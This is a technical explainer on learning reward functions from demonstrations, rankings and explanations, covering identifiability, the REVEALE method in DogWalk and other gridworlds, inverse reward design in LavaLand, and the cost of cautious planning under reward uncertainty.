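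A reward can also fit every demonstration while making an action that nobody took look best. In their 2026 paper on learning without an optimal demonstrator, Kim and colleagues suggest a penalty that requires each unobserved action to have a lower value than the state in which it is taken. If no driver ever mounted the pavement to get past a person with dogs, the penalty would discourage rewards that favour doing so. It would also discourage rewards that favour a good manoeuvre no driver had thought of. The penalty doesn't help the learner choose between braking and driving on when it meets a lone dog, because neither action was observed in that state.

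### Ambiguity that survives full coverage

Some ambiguity would remain even if people ranked every possible pair of trips. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data of each kind. It groups the rewards that a given kind of data cannot distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result in the intended use.

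Scaling is the simplest case, because multiplying a reward by a positive number changes neither the order of any two trips nor the best policy. The scale matters only when someone combines the reward with another one. For example, if engineers add a hand-written penalty for delay, a learned penalty of 0.5 for hitting a dog will lead to different driving from a penalty of 50.

Adding a constant to every state's reward changes a trajectory's total by the constant times the number of states. If the two trips in each pair are equally long, both totals change by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The constant is harmless if the car cannot affect how long the task lasts, but it can be disastrous otherwise. Suppose a crash gives −50 points and ends the trip, all other states give 0, and the rest of the drive would take ten minutes, or 60 logged states. With a constant of −1 per state,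 driving home totals −60 points and crashing at once totals −51, so a car that maximizes reward would crash.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It gives each state s a potential b(s) and adds γb(s′) − b(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential is higher near the destination, the car earns points for approaching it and loses them again if it turns back. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the discounted additions are

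(γb(s₁) − b(s₀)) + γ(γb(s₂) − b(s₁)) + … = γᵀb(s_T) − b(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel, so only those at the two ends remain. The ranking of two trips is therefore unchanged if γᵀb(s_T) − b(s₀) is the same for both, which is true when they have the same length, the same starting potential and the same final potential. If trips go on forever and γ is below 1, the final term vanishes and only the starting potentials need to match.

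Potential shaping is harmless for planning because it preserves the best policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues consider trips that go on forever, and assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that β is known. Under these assumptions, unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trips determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards for unreachable moves. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping in which every state has the same potential.

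Comparing short clips can reveal more, since clips may end at different potentials. In principle, comparing all possible clips determines the reward for every possible move. But some of these comparisons would be strange to ask a passenger to make, such as whether a single move is better than an empty clip.

Random mistakes in the labels also add information. If passengers prefer trip A to trip B 73% of the time and β = 1, trip A's reward must be about one point higher. Labels that are never wrong show only which trip has the higher reward. A passenger may always rank arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above crashing, but this order doesn't determine how much risk of a crash is worth taking to arrive on time. Skalse and colleagues conclude that perfect comparisons can be insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. The advantage of noisy labels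 depends on whether each pair has many labels and whether people make mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

Rankings have another advantage over demonstrations when road conditions change. Suppose a car braking on a dry road stops cleanly 99% of the time and skids 1%. A driver's decisions to brake depend only on the average reward of braking. A reward of −1 for a clean stop and +99 for a skid averages zero, so it fits the driver's behaviour as well as a reward of zero for both. On an icy road where braking causes a skid 30% of the time, the same reward averages 29, and a car that learned it would brake in order to skid. Ranking a trip with a skid below the same trip without one rules this reward out.

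Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. If a method learns a reward only from policies, and the outcome probabilities of an action then change, the learned reward for that action can have any average value.

Rankings do not help with states that were unreachable in training. For example, if the learner trains in a test town with no lone dogs, rankings cannot determine the reward for a state with one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reachable states in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's "inductive bias", its built-in tendency to choose some answers over others. This bias includes the selection rules above.

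### What a fixed dataset must contain

Offline learning means learning from a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts researchers who own a simulator and can create whatever variation they need with analysts who receive a log and cannot change how it was generated. The analyst's main question is whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Economists call this identification.

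Suppose the reward is linear in the features, with weights w, and let x be the difference in expected feature totals between two policies. The first policy is better when w·x > 0. Let d₁, d₂, … be the feature differences in the ranked pairs, preferred minus rejected, and suppose x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …. If all the coefficients are positive, the rankings alone establish that the first policy is better. If some are negative, the learner also needs to know how much better the preferred option is in each pair, which it can estimate from how often people disagree about that pair. If part of x can't be written as a combination of the ranked differences, and nothing limits the size of the weights, some rewards consistent with the rankings favour the first policy and others favour the second.

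A dataset therefore only has to cover the ways in which the best policy differs from the alternatives the learner might choose. Recordings from the city where every dog is on a lead may be enough for driving there. But in the village where dogs roam freely, a careful policy and a careless one differ in how often they keep driving when a lone dog is ahead, and none of the city's ranked trajectories differ in this way.

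Even when a scene appears in the data, a ranking method needs a pair in which the two trips treat it differently. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 trips past a lone dog, and the driver stops every time. The number of times the car drove on at a lone dog is then zero for both trips in every pair, so it cancels out of every difference. Demonstrations would at least show that drivers stop.

Kim and colleagues derive a coverage condition for demonstrations. They assume a known upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and spends enough time on state–action pairs that nobody has tried. For example, with rewards scaled to add up to 1 over all pairs,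 if the existing data cover 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends a fifth of the time outside them, a limit below 0.2/50, or 0.004, is sufficient.

They also prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can be enough if together they expose every seriously wrong reward. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The error measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the top score under the learned reward. The average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who missed most of the shortcuts.

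A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators and 64% of the time with just one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Kim and colleagues left ranking methods out of the grid test, partly because they performed worse than both other methods. They prove that, for some datasets, a ranking method's error stays above a fixed level even when their own method's error bound is close to zero. The proof doesn't show how common such datasets are. Their method also needs the limits on each demonstrator's shortfall, which people may not know.

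When a fixed dataset lacks the necessary coverage, a common approach is pessimism, which scores each policy by its worst plausible reward. A pessimistic car stops for a lone dog, and also for an unfamiliar plastic bag, because driving on might carry a huge penalty while stopping causes only a known delay.

### Separating values from mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that people's labels follow the intended reward, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann studied inverse reinforcement learning without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

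Someone who always stops for dogs may be a good driver who wants them safe. A driver who wants to hit dogs but always chooses the worst action for that purpose would behave the same way, and so would one who has no goals and stops out of habit. Further observation cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict the same action in every state. The lone-dog problem is different, because one suitable recording could reduce it.

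Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify a person's real values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The explanation with no goals is also among the shortest. They argue that a realistic account would be much longer, because it would have to include how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

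The argument about reversed signs is hard to dispute, though it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The claim about realistic accounts is weaker because the paper presents it as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. The paper concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or how they plan that observation alone cannot supply.

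Rankings require a much weaker assumption than demonstrations do, because the driver's skill and motives no longer matter. The learner only has to assume that passengers tend to choose the trip that is better by their own standards. It still needs this assumption because labelling is also behaviour. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability the same, so the labels alone cannot rule out a passenger who tends to pick the worse trip. The learner rules this out by assuming that β is positive, which few people would dispute.

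Systematic mistakes are a more realistic problem. Passengers may judge a trip by its comfort and fail to notice how closely the car passed a cyclist. If passing closely avoids some braking, they will tend to prefer trips with close passes. The parameter β allows for random mistakes, but these mistakes all favor close passes, so more such labels would make the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Recording a wider range of scenes would not correct the error, because passengers make it in scenes the dataset already covers.

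## DogWalk: the example simulated, and a repair by explanation

Mahmud and colleagues built DogWalk, a simulated version of the street scene, to find out what a car learns from recordings that never show dogs and people separately. Each state has five features: the location, a human, a dog, a human and a dog together, and harmless objects. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Including the combined human-and-dog feature allows the reward to express R2 (stopping only for pedestrians with dogs).

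All four candidate rewards fit into this scheme. If we leave out location and choose a penalty of one point for illustration, these are the weights for driving on:

| Reward function | Human | Dog | Human and dog together | Harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: pedestrians | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2: pedestrians with dogs | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| R3: pedestrians or dogs (intended) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
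| R4: any object | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A person with a dog activates the first three features at once, so driving on loses one point under every reward. The +1 in R3 and R4 prevents a double penalty, because the scene counts as both a human and a dog.

### More trajectories did not help

Mahmud and colleagues generated the training trajectories by imperfectly solving training versions of DogWalk in which humans and dogs always appeared together. The test versions had different starting points and different risky places, so the car met states that the training data lacked. The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 random seeds, generating a new dataset each time.

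The baseline was B-REX, the Bayesian ranking method that Brown, Coleman and colleagues published in 2020. It ranked the training trajectories almost perfectly. But in the test versions, a car that planned with B-REX's most probable reward scored −4.19 on average and −6.8 in the worst case, compared with an average of −2.00 for a car that planned with the true reward.

Mahmud and colleagues also varied the number of training trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measured how accurately the learned reward ranked pairs of test trajectories. B-REX stopped improving at 128 trajectories, and T-REX, which they used in worlds where the reward is not a weighted sum, stopped improving at 1,024. The extra trajectories contained no information about the new situations.

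All these trajectories came from the same source, so the experiment shows that more data from that source does not help, but it does not test whether more varied data would.

### Repair by explanation

The repair that Mahmud and colleagues propose does not need a recording of a lone dog. They call it REVEALE, short for reward verification and re-alignment using explanations. A person, the tester, checks the reasons behind the learned reward in scenes that the recordings do contain. The procedure goes in rounds:

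1. The software computes the posterior from the ranked trajectories and takes the most probable reward.
2. For a state from the recordings, such as a person walking two dogs, it displays the reward and a number for each feature, which shows how much that feature influences the reward.
3. The tester approves or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester can write down the correct numbers. Otherwise the software draws another reward from the posterior and displays its explanation of the same state, and the tester picks the better of the two.
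5. The software adds the feedback to its data, computes a new posterior and begins again. It stops when the tester has approved the explanations of all the chosen states.

The new posterior is Bayes' rule with one more factor:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R).

D is the set of ranked trajectories, as before, and C is the feedback on explanations. P(C | R) is zero for any reward that contradicts the feedback and equal for all the others. If the tester ranks one explanation above another, a reward is consistent with that ranking only if its own explanation is more similar to the higher-ranked one. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues measure similarity by the angle between the two lists of numbers.

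In the street scene, the recordings leave each of the four rewards with a probability of 25%. Suppose the software picks R2. A 2024 follow-up by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, gives an example of the explanation the tester might see: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low number for dogs is a warning that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, even though no such dog is in the scene. The tester rejects this explanation and picks R3's when the software offers it.

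With the weights in the table above, this ranking eliminates R2 and leaves R1, R3 and R4 at one third each. If R1 comes up next, the tester sees a zero for dogs and again prefers R3, which leaves R3 and R4 at one half each. If R4 then comes up, the tester sees a penalty for harmless objects, and a third ranking leaves only R3. Three rankings are always enough with four candidates, because each one eliminates at least the reward whose explanation came second. All three rankings can be about the same familiar scene.

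### Why a ranked explanation adds information

Mahmud and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation. The simplest is the gradient, which gives the change in reward for a small change in each feature. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, including those for features absent from the scene. A tester looking at a street without a plastic bag can therefore see that the car has a penalty for harmless objects.

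Ranking the explanation of a reward with weights w₁ above that of a reward with weights w₂ requires

w·(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) > 0,

where the hats mean that both lists are scaled to length one. This has the same form as the constraint from a ranked pair of trips, but the cut can fall elsewhere. Two recorded trips differ only in ways that the recordings contain. Two rewards drawn from the posterior have both passed the trajectory rankings, so they tend to differ in the directions that those rankings leave undetermined.

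In the earlier case with one weight for a human and one for a dog, a quarter of the rewards that fitted the rankings had the wrong sign for the dog. If the tester then ranks the explanation (−1, −½) above (−1, 0), that eliminates all of these rewards, as well as those whose penalty for the dog is less than about 24% of the penalty for the human. Two thirds of the rewards that fitted the rankings remain.

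The paper estimates how many such rankings a tester would need. To remove x% of the possible rewards on average, it gives

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)),

so seven rankings would remove 99%. The formula relies on the halving result for random rankings, and Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not behave like random vectors. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at 64 ranked pairs of explanations for linear rewards and 256 for the others. Sixty-four judgements is a lot of work for a reward with five features, when two rankings of the right missing scenes could have settled the four-reward example. The advantage of REVEALE is that nobody has to find those scenes.

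A separate proposition guarantees that the final reward will fit both the ranked trajectories and the approved explanations, given complete trust in the labels. But it is the intended reward only if the feedback has excluded all other reward functions.

### Gradients and saliency maps in DogWalk

With gradient explanations, the repair closed almost the whole gap between the baseline and the optimum:

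| Reward used by the car | Average total reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| B-REX without repair | −4.19 | −6.8 |
| Repaired with gradient explanations | −2.01 | −2.1 |
| Repaired with saliency maps | −15.6 | −23.0 |
| True reward | −2.00 | – |

None of these figures changed when the simulated tester only ranked pairs instead of supplying the exact explanation. In DogWalk, LIME, which explains a state by fitting a simple weighted sum to the rewards of many similar states, did as well as the gradient.

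However, Mahmud and colleagues found that with ranked gradient or LIME explanations, the car still entered risky states 11% of the time in DogWalk. They describe the penalty for these states as large, which is hard to reconcile with an average only 0.01 below the optimum.

The car did much worse with the saliency maps than with no repair. A saliency map is the gradient without its signs, so it can show that dogs matter a lot, but not whether the car gains or loses points by driving on. The map for R3 is (1, 1, 1, 0), and so is the map for a reward that has the same penalties except that it gives the car points for driving on at a lone dog. The paper proves that even an exact saliency map can leave up to 2ᵈ possible rewards, where d is the number of weights.

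The ranked trajectories eliminate some of these rewards but not enough. Three non-zero weights allow eight combinations of signs. The recordings require a negative total for driving on when the car meets a person with a dog, and four of the eight combinations give one. Two of those four reward the car for driving on when it meets either a lone dog or a lone human.

B-REX can also get the sign wrong, as Mahmud and colleagues point out, so the missing signs do not fully explain why the repair did harm. The size of the weights probably explains the rest, because the feedback pushes the reward weight on the dog towards its true size without settling its sign. A car whose reward had barely depended on dogs may then be strongly rewarded for driving at them. In the worst cases, the baseline fell 4.8 points short of the optimum and the saliency maps fell 21 points short, which fits this explanation.

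The illustration from 2024 has a similar weakness. Its four numbers are all positive and add up to one, like shares of importance. A tester who sees 0.5 for a pedestrian with dogs would also need to know whether that feature raises or lowers the reward.

### The other four worlds

Mahmud and colleagues ran the same comparison in four other small worlds. The table gives average total rewards, with the worst case in brackets. Both repairs use ranked explanations.

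| World | Gap in the training data | Baseline | Gradient repair | Saliency repair | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 (−7.1) | 2.00 (2.0) | 2.00 (2.0) | 2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 (−7.8) | −2.50 (−2.5) | −5.50 (−5.5) | −2.50 |
| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good phone reception have bad accident records | −6.20 (−24.0) | −4.41 (−4.7) | −4.51 (−4.8) | −3.58 |
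| CoinRush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 (0.0) | 29.11 (17.7) | 28.57 (17.0) | 29.34 |

Saliency maps worked perfectly in WaterWorld because the recordings already show that something about the wet squares is bad. The tester only has to indicate that it is the water and not the position on the grid. In LavaLand, the recordings don't show the sign, meaning whether a feature is good or bad.

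The 2023 workshop version by Mahmud and colleagues reports different figures, including DogWalk scores of −6.10 for the baseline, −13.5 for saliency maps and −2.60 for the optimum, but the order is the same. Its LavaLand figures also support the explanation about signs. Saliency maps averaged −5.50 there, halfway between the optimum of −2.5 and the worst case of −8.5, as would be expected from choosing the sign of the lava weight at random. The two versions disagree most about CoinRush. The baseline scored 33.30 out of a possible 35 in the workshop version and 0 in the later one, so the size of its failure depends heavily on how the researchers set up the world.

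In AVNav, where the reward is not a weighted sum, the ranked gradient explanations closed about two thirds of the gap, compared with all of it in LavaLand. In CoinRush, the other world with such a reward, the results were close to the optimum on average, but the worst case was 17.7.

We would roughly expect this from the mathematics. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same in every state, so an explanation of a familiar scene is also correct for an unfamiliar one. A neural network's gradient can differ between a scene with a person and dogs and a scene with a lone dog, so an explanation of the first is only indirect evidence about the second.

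### What the one-explanation guarantee assumes

The paper's strongest theoretical result is that a single exact gradient explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity from a linear reward. The proof is one line long, because the exact gradient is the vector of intended weights. Supplying it amounts to writing the reward function by hand, which the tester could have done before anyone recorded a trip. The result therefore does not show how to help people who cannot write down what they want.

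*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) had already considered the same shortcut in the other direction. It describes a "driver's test" that checks whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's. The test starts with the person's reward and compares the best action in each state with every worse one. Each comparison gives a difference in expected feature totals. If the robot's weights give all these differences a positive score, whatever is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. Many of the differences are redundant, so the test can be very short. In a grid world with water around an island, two questions were enough. One checked that the robot preferred reaching its goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred wandering to entering the water.

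The quickest version of the test is to ask the robot for its weights. This takes one question, but Brown and colleagues describe this setting as "mainly of theoretical interest". Asking for a gradient explanation of a linear reward is equivalent, because the gradient with respect to the features is the weights.

Mahmud and colleagues object that the driver's test can detect a wrong reward but not correct it, which is fair, since the test was never meant to correct rewards. They also object that it can only check situations that occur in training, which is too strong. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to verify a robot in infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward but differ in their actions, transition probabilities and starting points. The theorem assumes a tester who knows the correct reward, can build any test environment and can see everything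 the robot would do in it. For a tester who has only the recorded trips, the objection is right, because R1, R2, R3 and R4 would all pass a test made from trips past people with dogs.

### Is ranking explanations easier?

Mahmud and colleagues accept that exact explanations are hard to get outside simple problems, but argue that ranking two explanations is more realistic because the tester only has to recognise the better one. The tester must be able to reason about which features make a state good or bad, but doesn't have to think of every missing scene. This requires less foresight, since a designer who forgot to record a lone dog may still notice that the number next to "dog" is too low.

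This works only if the word "dog" is on the screen. If the engineers gave the car one feature for pedestrians and another for everything else, no explanation would have a separate number for dogs. With REVEALE, someone still has to think ahead, but they list features instead of scenes, which makes for a shorter list.

The better explanation may also be hard to recognise. The intended reward, R3, gives a weight of +1 to a human and a dog together. This is correct because it cancels the double penalty, but it looks like a bonus for driving at people who are walking their dogs. R2 has a penalty of −1 in the same place, which looks much safer, so a careful person might well choose it. The engineers could avoid the problem by leaving out the combined feature, but the car could then not represent rewards like R2, even where people wanted one.

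The simulated testers in the experiments could not make this mistake because they always picked the explanation closer to the true weights. The theory also assumes that every ranking is correct and that the tester and the software measure similarity in the same way.

In the linear version, a reward that contradicts a single piece of feedback gets a probability of zero, so one wrong ranking permanently eliminates the intended reward. If a tester got each ranking right 99% of the time, the intended reward would have about a 53% chance of surviving 64 rankings. At 95% accuracy, the chance would be about 4%. The surviving rewards might still be close to the intended one, especially if the mistakes were about near-ties. Mistakes do less damage in the version for neural networks, which penalizes contradictions but weighs the penalty against the rest of the data.

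Approvals carry a similar risk, because the algorithm records an approved explanation as exact. If a tester approves a set of weights as good enough, even though the penalty for dogs is a little low, the weights are fixed at those values.

### What tests with people have found

Neither version of the paper reports a study with human testers, and neither does the 2024 follow-up by Mahmud and colleagues. The follow-up does propose future work on explanations in ordinary language and on guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester.

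Two of the three researchers took up the first idea in *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024). Their system uses a language model to turn a person's instructions and comments into candidate weights, then refines those weights using rankings of trajectories. They tested it on planning car routes and on a simulated household robot. With five pieces of feedback in the household task, the best model for predicting preferences got 92% of unseen comparisons right, compared with 82% for B-REX. With many rankings, B-REX became fairly accurate at planning routes, but its weights still pointed in the wrong direction, the same ambiguity that appeared in DogWalk.

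The language models also made errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions, and its policies in the household task were further from the optimum than B-REX's. More capable models may avoid these errors.

The people in these experiments were again simulated. Their instructions came from two sets of 50 templates, and the researchers left user studies to future work. The researchers assumed that people cannot compare two routes when the features they care about most are nearly equal in both. Under that assumption, the simulated people could answer about 64% of randomly chosen route comparisons, but only 43% of those that the software rated as most informative. If the same is true of explanations, the pairs that would reduce ambiguity fastest may be the ones that testers find hardest to rank.

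*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a reward by showing how a changed trajectory would score. It also postpones the test with people, recommending a user study as the next step. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), the researchers gave participants an explanation of a reward, asked them to rank its features by importance, and compared their rankings with the true one. A similar experiment could measure how often testers rank REVEALE's explanations correctly.

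Evidence from reward design suggests that people do not find reward functions easy to judge without other information. In the user study from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 64% of participants least liked the condition that showed them only the reward functions. A score for agreement with the expert's rankings helped most of them choose better. The participants had experience with reinforcement learning, so passengers or safety inspectors might find the task even harder.

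An explanation can also be useful when no one has to judge weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had a robot arm name the feature it was uncertain about and ask 12 people for new demonstrations. The resulting rewards were better than when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, though the gain depended on how the learning algorithm weighted the new demonstrations. Participants never chose between two explanations, so the ranking step in REVEALE remains untested with people.

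## LavaLand: a terrain missing from training, and acting under uncertainty

REVEALE is meant to correct the reward before the car drives. A robot can instead treat several rewards as possible and choose actions that would not be disastrous under any of them. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried this in LavaLand, a grid world where each square has a type of terrain.

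In the LavaLand example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects only dirt, grass and targets, and her reward works well on maps made of these. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Anything her reward implies about lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

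Lava is missing from the training maps altogether, like ice from the summer trips, so the maps don't show even whether it is good or bad. The dogs, by contrast, were in the recordings but always beside people. Alice also supplies a written reward instead of ranked trips. (Mahmud and colleagues used ranked trips in the LavaLand where they tested REVEALE.)

### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read together with the maps she had in mind. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on those maps, as judged by her intended reward. If w̃ are the weights she wrote and w is a candidate for the intended weights, then

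P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the list of feature totals, averaged over the robot's trips on the training map when it plans with w̃, and β represents confidence in Alice's skill as a designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. Hers sends the robot over eight squares of dirt, and the other sends it on a shortcut over two squares of dirt and three of grass. Let β be 1 and each dirt square score −1. A candidate reward that gives grass −4 scores the two routes −8 and −14, so the probability of Alice's choice under it is 99.8%. A candidate that gives grass −1 scores them −8 and −5, and the probability falls to 5%. The robot can infer that Alice probably dislikes grass. But neither route touches lava, so the formula multiplies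 the lava weight by zero in every term. Lava weights of −100 and +100 are therefore each as probable as they were before.

The inference requires the robot to know which maps Alice used. If it wrongly believed that they contained lava, it would take the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a related mistake, where the robot is wrong about the options a person had. In the most extreme case, the robot's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. In other cases, the mistake provably makes no difference on average.

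### Planning for the worst case

A posterior does not by itself make a robot careful. The expected reward of a trip equals its reward under the average weights. If lava's weight is equally likely to be +100 or −100, its average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that is quicker.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of candidate weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and had the robot choose the trip that maximises

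Σₛ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s).

Each square on the trip gets the lowest score that any sampled reward assigns it. "Inverse Reward Design" also tested using a single worst reward for the whole trip, which was much less reliable. The paper suggests that this is because one sampled reward then has to give every kind of terrain a low score at once, whereas the square-by-square version only needs some sampled reward to give lava a low score.

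The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a feature for lava, which is never active in training.
- Two sensors agree about every square in training, but on lava one of them reads "target" and the other "grass".
- The robot has no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers for each square, and a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
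- A classifier first sorts every square into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on its output.

The version with two sensors has the same structure as the dog example, because two features always appear together until the robot is in use. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. It entered lava less often than the literal robot in the first two versions, and the results with raw numbers were similar. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which can misclassify a lava square as a target before the robot can be cautious about it.

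The researchers published the rates as a bar chart without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was. In the first two versions, they drew the "written" reward at random, so the literal robot's weight on lava was arbitrary and they did not test any designer's real mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning can go wrong because it depends on where each reward puts its zero. In the dog scene, when the car meets a lone dog, R1 and R2 score stopping at −1 and driving on at 0, while R3 and R4 score stopping at 0 and driving on at −10. The worst score is −1 for stopping and −10 for driving on, so the car stops. If ten points are added to both scores under R3 and R4, every ranking keeps the same probability, but the worst score for driving on rises to 0 while the worst for stopping stays at −1, so the car drives on.

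This doesn't affect planning by expected reward, because the shift adds the same amount to both actions. A worst-case planner, however, needs a common reference point. The researchers tried three and got the best results with the average features of the training trips, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### What caution costs

Suppose the car in the dog scene has only the original recordings, so each of the four rewards has a probability of 25%. The penalties are still 10 points for wrongly driving on and 1 point for stopping needlessly. At a lone dog, R3 and R4 require a stop, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for driving on and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points for stopping. At a plastic bag, only R4 requires a stop.

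| Scene | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Dog alone | 5 | 0.5 |
| Plastic bag | 2.5 | 0.75 |

The car stops in all three scenes, as it would if it had learned R4. It would stop even without a special aversion to risk, because the two penalties are so unequal.

If R3 is the intended reward, the cautious car makes no mistakes with dogs or people but loses a point at every bag. A car that had wrongly learned R1 would lose ten points at every lone dog and nothing at bags. On a route with more than ten bags for each lone dog, the R1 car would score higher by the passengers' standard. The cautious car loses points because it has no evidence against R4, but it is still making the best decision it can with the information it has.

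The car should stop for a bag if the probability p of R4 satisfies 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11. More generally, the threshold is c/(c + D), where c is the penalty for a needless stop and D the penalty for wrongly driving on. Raising D to 100 lowers the threshold to 1/101, so the car needs stronger evidence before it ignores bags. A motorcyclist close behind raises c, and therefore the threshold. With D at 10, if c exceeds about 3.3 points, the car drives past the bag even when R4 has a probability of 25%, though it still stops for the dog.

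Stricter forms of caution require even more evidence. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst results, such as the worst tenth.

| Planning rule | The car stops for a bag while R4's probability is above |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 9.1% |
| Best average in the worst tenth of cases | 1% |
| Best worst case | 0% |

A single ranking that puts driving past a bag above stopping for it lowers R4's probability from 25% to about 0.002%, which is enough for the car to drive past under the first two rules. A strict worst-case planner would keep stopping, because Bayes' rule never brings the probability to exactly zero. A planner that works from a sample, as in LavaLand, ignores R4 once it is too improbable to appear in the sample. A ranking about a lone dog does not improve the car's behaviour around bags, since it raises R4's probability to 39%.

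Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much caution reduces performance on 100 random grids of 64 squares. An expert's five short demonstrations covered at most 25 of the squares. The researchers computed the posterior with a slow, accurate method and with QVIRL, their faster approximation. They then planned either for the average reward or for the worst tenth of the posterior. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward.

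| Posterior and plan | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, planned for the average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate, planned for the worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, planned for the average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, planned for the worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the accurate posterior, caution lowered the average by 4.4 points, raised the worst tenth by 2.2, and made almost no difference under the true reward. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst tenth by 0.7, which is less than the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL is less accurate about improbable rewards than about the average one. A cautious planner relies on those improbable rewards, so caution based on a rough posterior can lower the average a lot while barely improving the worst cases.

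Caution can also keep a robot from learning. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied risk from chance events in the environment. They note that risk-averse agents explore too little, settle for poor policies and sometimes never reach the goal. Their agent uses optimistic estimates to explore places it knows little about, while still trying to respect safety limits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends a guarantee of safe exploration to unknown rewards and costs. The agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than its learning time, provided that its model reliably estimates its own uncertainty.

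This kind of exploration works when the agent can observe its reward. A car that drives past a bag observes only that nothing happened, so it has to ask its passengers whether they approve.

### Which question to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would need to ask questions, because one that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a giant pot of gold. In his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell calculated what a robot gains by letting a person overrule it. If the person always decides correctly, the gain is the smaller of the two expected losses. It is 0.75 points at the bag and 0.5 at the lone dog, and it falls to zero when the robot is certain what the person wants. The gain can be negative if the person decides badly. For example, Hadfield-Menell says a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler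 to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

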